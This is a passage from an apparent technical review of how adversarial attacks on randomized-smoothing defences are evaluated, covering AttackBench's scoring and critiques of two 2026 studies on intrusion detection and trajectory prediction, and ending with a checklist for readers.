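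One of Maho and colleagues' results supports this reading. The attacks needed larger perturbations when the defender took fewer votes. The ideal smoothed classifier and its boundary don't depend on the number of votes, so the perturbations grew because the search became harder. All three attacks use binary search, which is sensitive to noisy labels. Maho and colleagues therefore recommend small samples as a practical defence, but a white-box attacker can average over as many noisy copies as needed.

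Small certificates also inflate ratios. At σ = 0.05 with 100,000 draws, no certificate can exceed 0.19, so an attack that stops at 5.7 is at least 30 times the certified radius away. An image with a certified radius of 0.01 and an adversarial example at 0.30 also has a ratio of 30, but its bracket is only 0.29 wide. Evaluations should report the difference as well as the ratio.

Maho and colleagues also found that a larger σ lowered accuracy without making the classifier noticeably harder to attack. The retrained network at σ = 0.25 had about the same accuracy and measured robustness as the standard one at σ = 0.15, even though its certified radii were larger. Either the larger certificates were tighter, or their attacks were too weak to detect a real improvement. A gradient attack on the same classifiers could help determine which.

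### Attacking the base classifier instead

An adversarial example that changes the smoothed prediction gives an upper bound on r*, however the attacker found it. The source of the gradients matters when the attack fails, since an attack optimised against the base classifier may fail on the smoothed classifier only because the two have different boundaries.

Maho and colleagues use an approximation from reliability engineering to explain how the effect of smoothing depends on the curvature of the base classifier's boundary. Smoothing leaves a flat boundary in place. It moves the boundary towards the image if the boundary curves around the correct class, and away from the image if it curves around the wrong class.

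In high dimensions, even slight curvature in the base classifier's boundary can noticeably shift the smoothed boundary. Suppose that the correct class of a CIFAR-10 classifier fills a ball of radius 1,000σ. At σ = 0.5 the radius is 500, while the longest diagonal of the space of valid images is only 55, so the ball's surface is almost flat across that space. But noise moves the input about 55σ, nearly all of it sideways, and over that distance the surface curves back by 55²/2,000 ≈ 1.5σ. The smoothed boundary therefore lies about 0.77 inside the original one. If the wrong class fills the ball instead, an attacker has to go about 0.77 beyond the base classifier's boundary to change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

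Maho and colleagues give an example of the second kind on ResNet-50. They found an adversarial example for the base network with a white-box attack, then continued in the same direction. The smoothed prediction changed only after a further distance of about 4.0.

Dimitrov and colleagues also built their examples on the base classifier. Their measure of strength, the certified radius around the adversarial point, tends to be higher for longer perturbations. On the flat boundary, a perturbation of norm s that crosses the plane at 0.5 has a strength of s − 0.5. The measure is therefore fair only between perturbations of similar length, so it suits fixed-budget attacks better.

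To control the length, they limited the distance for each image to the smallest at which at least 10% of 500 attacks on the base network succeeded. They left out images whose limit was more than a third larger than the certified radius. If a point from the middle of a provably adversarial region lay beyond the distance limit, they projected it onto the ball of that size. Even the 95th percentile of the individual PGD attacks reached only 37% to 61% of the strength of these points, depending on the network.

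Two choices by Dimitrov and colleagues limit this result. For every method, they used the σ at which their own method scored best, and they didn't compare their examples with an attack on the smoothed probabilities. The result supports looking for points deep inside an adversarial region when the attacker has only the base classifier's gradients, but it doesn't show whether such points would beat SmoothAdv.

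### A common scale for attacks

Papers that propose attacks tend to choose their own models, settings and measures of success. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, instead put 102 implementations of 20 attacks through the same protocol:

1. Count every forward and backward pass through the model, and stop the attack after 2,000 passes per image.
2. Record the smallest successful perturbation that appeared at any point, even if the attack itself returns its last iterate.
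3. For fixed-budget attacks, search over ε for the smallest budget that works, so that they also produce a distance.
4. For each image, take the smallest distance that any attack found. Together, these distances define a reference attack.
5. Compare each attack's accuracy curve with that of the reference attack.

The score for one model is called local optimality:

ξ = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

Here ρ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the reference attack breaks every image. A and A* are the areas under the accuracy curves of the tested attack and the reference attack, from zero to ε₀. A score of 1 means the tested attack matched the reference on every image.

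Suppose the reference distances for five images are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. Then ρ = 0.8, ε₀ = 1.4 and A* is 0.60. Another attack finds examples at distances 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.2, and fails on the last image. Its area is 0.67, so its score is (1.12 − 0.67)/(1.12 − 0.60) = 0.87. Failing on the last image doesn't lower its score, because the curves stop at 1.4.

The hardest image also sets the scale of the score. If its reference distance were 5 instead of 1.4, the same attack would score 0.97, even with the same results on the other four images. The score is useful for ranking attacks on one model, but the distances are easier to interpret.

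Under the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD tied for first with an average score of 92.9%, while FMN scored 90.8%. DDN took about 40% of APGD's running time and also ranked first on ImageNet. A fixed-budget attack such as APGD, combined with a search over ε, can therefore be about as good at finding small perturbations as an attack designed for the purpose.

The choice of implementation sometimes mattered much more. On ImageNet under the ℓ2 norm, one library's version of APGD scored 95.9% and the original scored 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues note that the two versions use different losses by default. An evaluator who compared DDN with the weaker version could easily conclude that minimum-norm attacks are far better.

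The protocol would need two changes for smoothed classifiers. First, the limit of 2,000 passes would have to be much higher, because it allows 1,000 steps on an ordinary network but only seven when each step uses 128 noisy copies. Second, every distance would have to pass a retest before it entered the reference curve, because steps 2 and 4 both keep the smallest apparent success.

### Two evaluations from 2026

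*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) smooths language models that read a description of network traffic and label it as normal or as a type of attack. The noise affects only the 14 to 27 features, depending on the dataset, that a remote attacker controls directly, such as port numbers and packet sizes.

Each noisy copy requires a run of an eight-billion-parameter model, so Li certifies with only 200 draws, which limits the certified radius to 1.83σ. For Qwen3-8B on the HIKARI-2021 dataset, the median certified radius equalled this limit at all three noise levels. It was 0.456 at σ = 0.25, 0.913 at σ = 0.5 and 1.826 at σ = 1.0. The classifier may be more robust than its certificates indicate, but they can't show by how much, or whether a larger σ made any real difference.

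The ceiling also affects the paper's comparison with its threat model, in which the attacker can change each controllable feature by up to 0.05. Certifying against changes to all 25 such features in HIKARI-2021 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 × √25 = 0.25. At σ = 0.25, no certified radius can be more than 1.8 times this threshold, the lower end of the range Li reports for the median radii.

Small radii are hard to certify with 200 draws. For a flat boundary and σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.05 requires about 69% of the votes, which corresponds to a true distance of about 0.12 from the boundary.

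Li reports abstentions separately, which helps explain one large difference. On the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, LLaMA3-8B had a certified accuracy of 76% at radius 0.05 when the noise affected only controllable features, and 4% when it affected all of them. The abstention rates were 8% and 68%, so most of the gap came from votes that were too close to certify. The model had also been trained only with noise on controllable features. Compared with a model trained for noise on all features, its advantage was 4 to 19 percentage points.

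The paper's empirical check is a transfer attack, so its perturbations weren't optimised against the smoothed vote, and their failures can't show whether the certificates are tight. A direct attack looks feasible, even though writing the features out as text blocks ordinary backpropagation. The gradient-free estimator would need 2π draws per coordinate, or 88 draws for 14 traffic features, to reduce its error to the size of the largest possible gradient. A few hundred draws per step should give a usable direction.

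The second evaluation concerns self-driving cars. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) smooths models that predict where another vehicle will go. The output is a path, so the smoothed model averages 20 predictions instead of counting votes. The attacker uses white-box PGD to change the vehicle's past movements by up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre. The paper measures damage as the average distance between the predicted and actual positions.

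Smoothing sometimes greatly reduced this error. On a dataset of German roundabouts, an attack limited to 0.25 metres raised one model's error from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. With the vehicle's control inputs smoothed during training and testing, the error rose only from 0.38 to 0.49 metres.

However, some results suggest that the attack was weak against the smoothed models. For the ADAPT model on a driving-simulator dataset, with noise of 1 metre on the positions, the error was 6.58 metres without an attack and fell to 6.21, 6.00 and 5.72 metres with the three attack limits. The attack starts from the unaltered input, so a search that kept its best point would never have lowered the error. Smaller reversals also appear in more accurate configurations. For example, with control noise equivalent to 0.25 metres, the same model had a larger error at an attack limit of 0.5 metres than at 1 metre.

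The gradients may have come from the unsmoothed model, or they may have been too noisy. The released code should show which model supplied them. In either case, the errors Schumann and colleagues report are lower bounds on the errors an attacker could cause, and smoothing may appear to help partly because the attack failed. A stronger test would average the predicted paths over many noise draws and differentiate the error of that average.

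### Checks for readers

A reader can test most published evaluations with a few questions.

1. **Did any confirmed attack succeed inside the certified radius?** With α = 0.001, at most about 10 of 10,000 certificates should be invalid on average, and an invalid certificate is often only slightly too large. Twenty or more confirmed successes would point to an error, such as different noise levels in the attack and the certificate, or distances in different units. Abstentions don't count as violations. Finding no violations is weak evidence, because a bad attack won't find any either.

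2. **Does the result stay the same as m grows?** The evaluator should repeat the attack at the largest budget with several times as many noise samples, on the same images. Suppose that, of 500 images, 20 fail only with the larger m and five only with the smaller. Robust accuracy has fallen by three percentage points, with a standard error of about one, so the smaller m was too small.

3. **Did the successes survive fresh noise?** The retest should use draws that played no part in finding or selecting the perturbation. For a minimum-norm attack, the reported norm should belong to the perturbation that passed, after any lengthening.

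4. **Does accuracy fall steadily to zero as the budget grows?** A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. If accuracy rises with ε, or some images survive an unlimited budget, the search has failed somewhere.

5. **Do the two formulations agree on individual images?** If DDN has a confirmed example at norm 0.4, PGD should succeed at ε = 0.5. If it doesn't, the evaluator can restart PGD from DDN's example. If PGD succeeds at 0.5 but DDN returns 0.8, DDN can restart from PGD's example. The final curve should use the smallest confirmed norm for each image, whichever attack found it.
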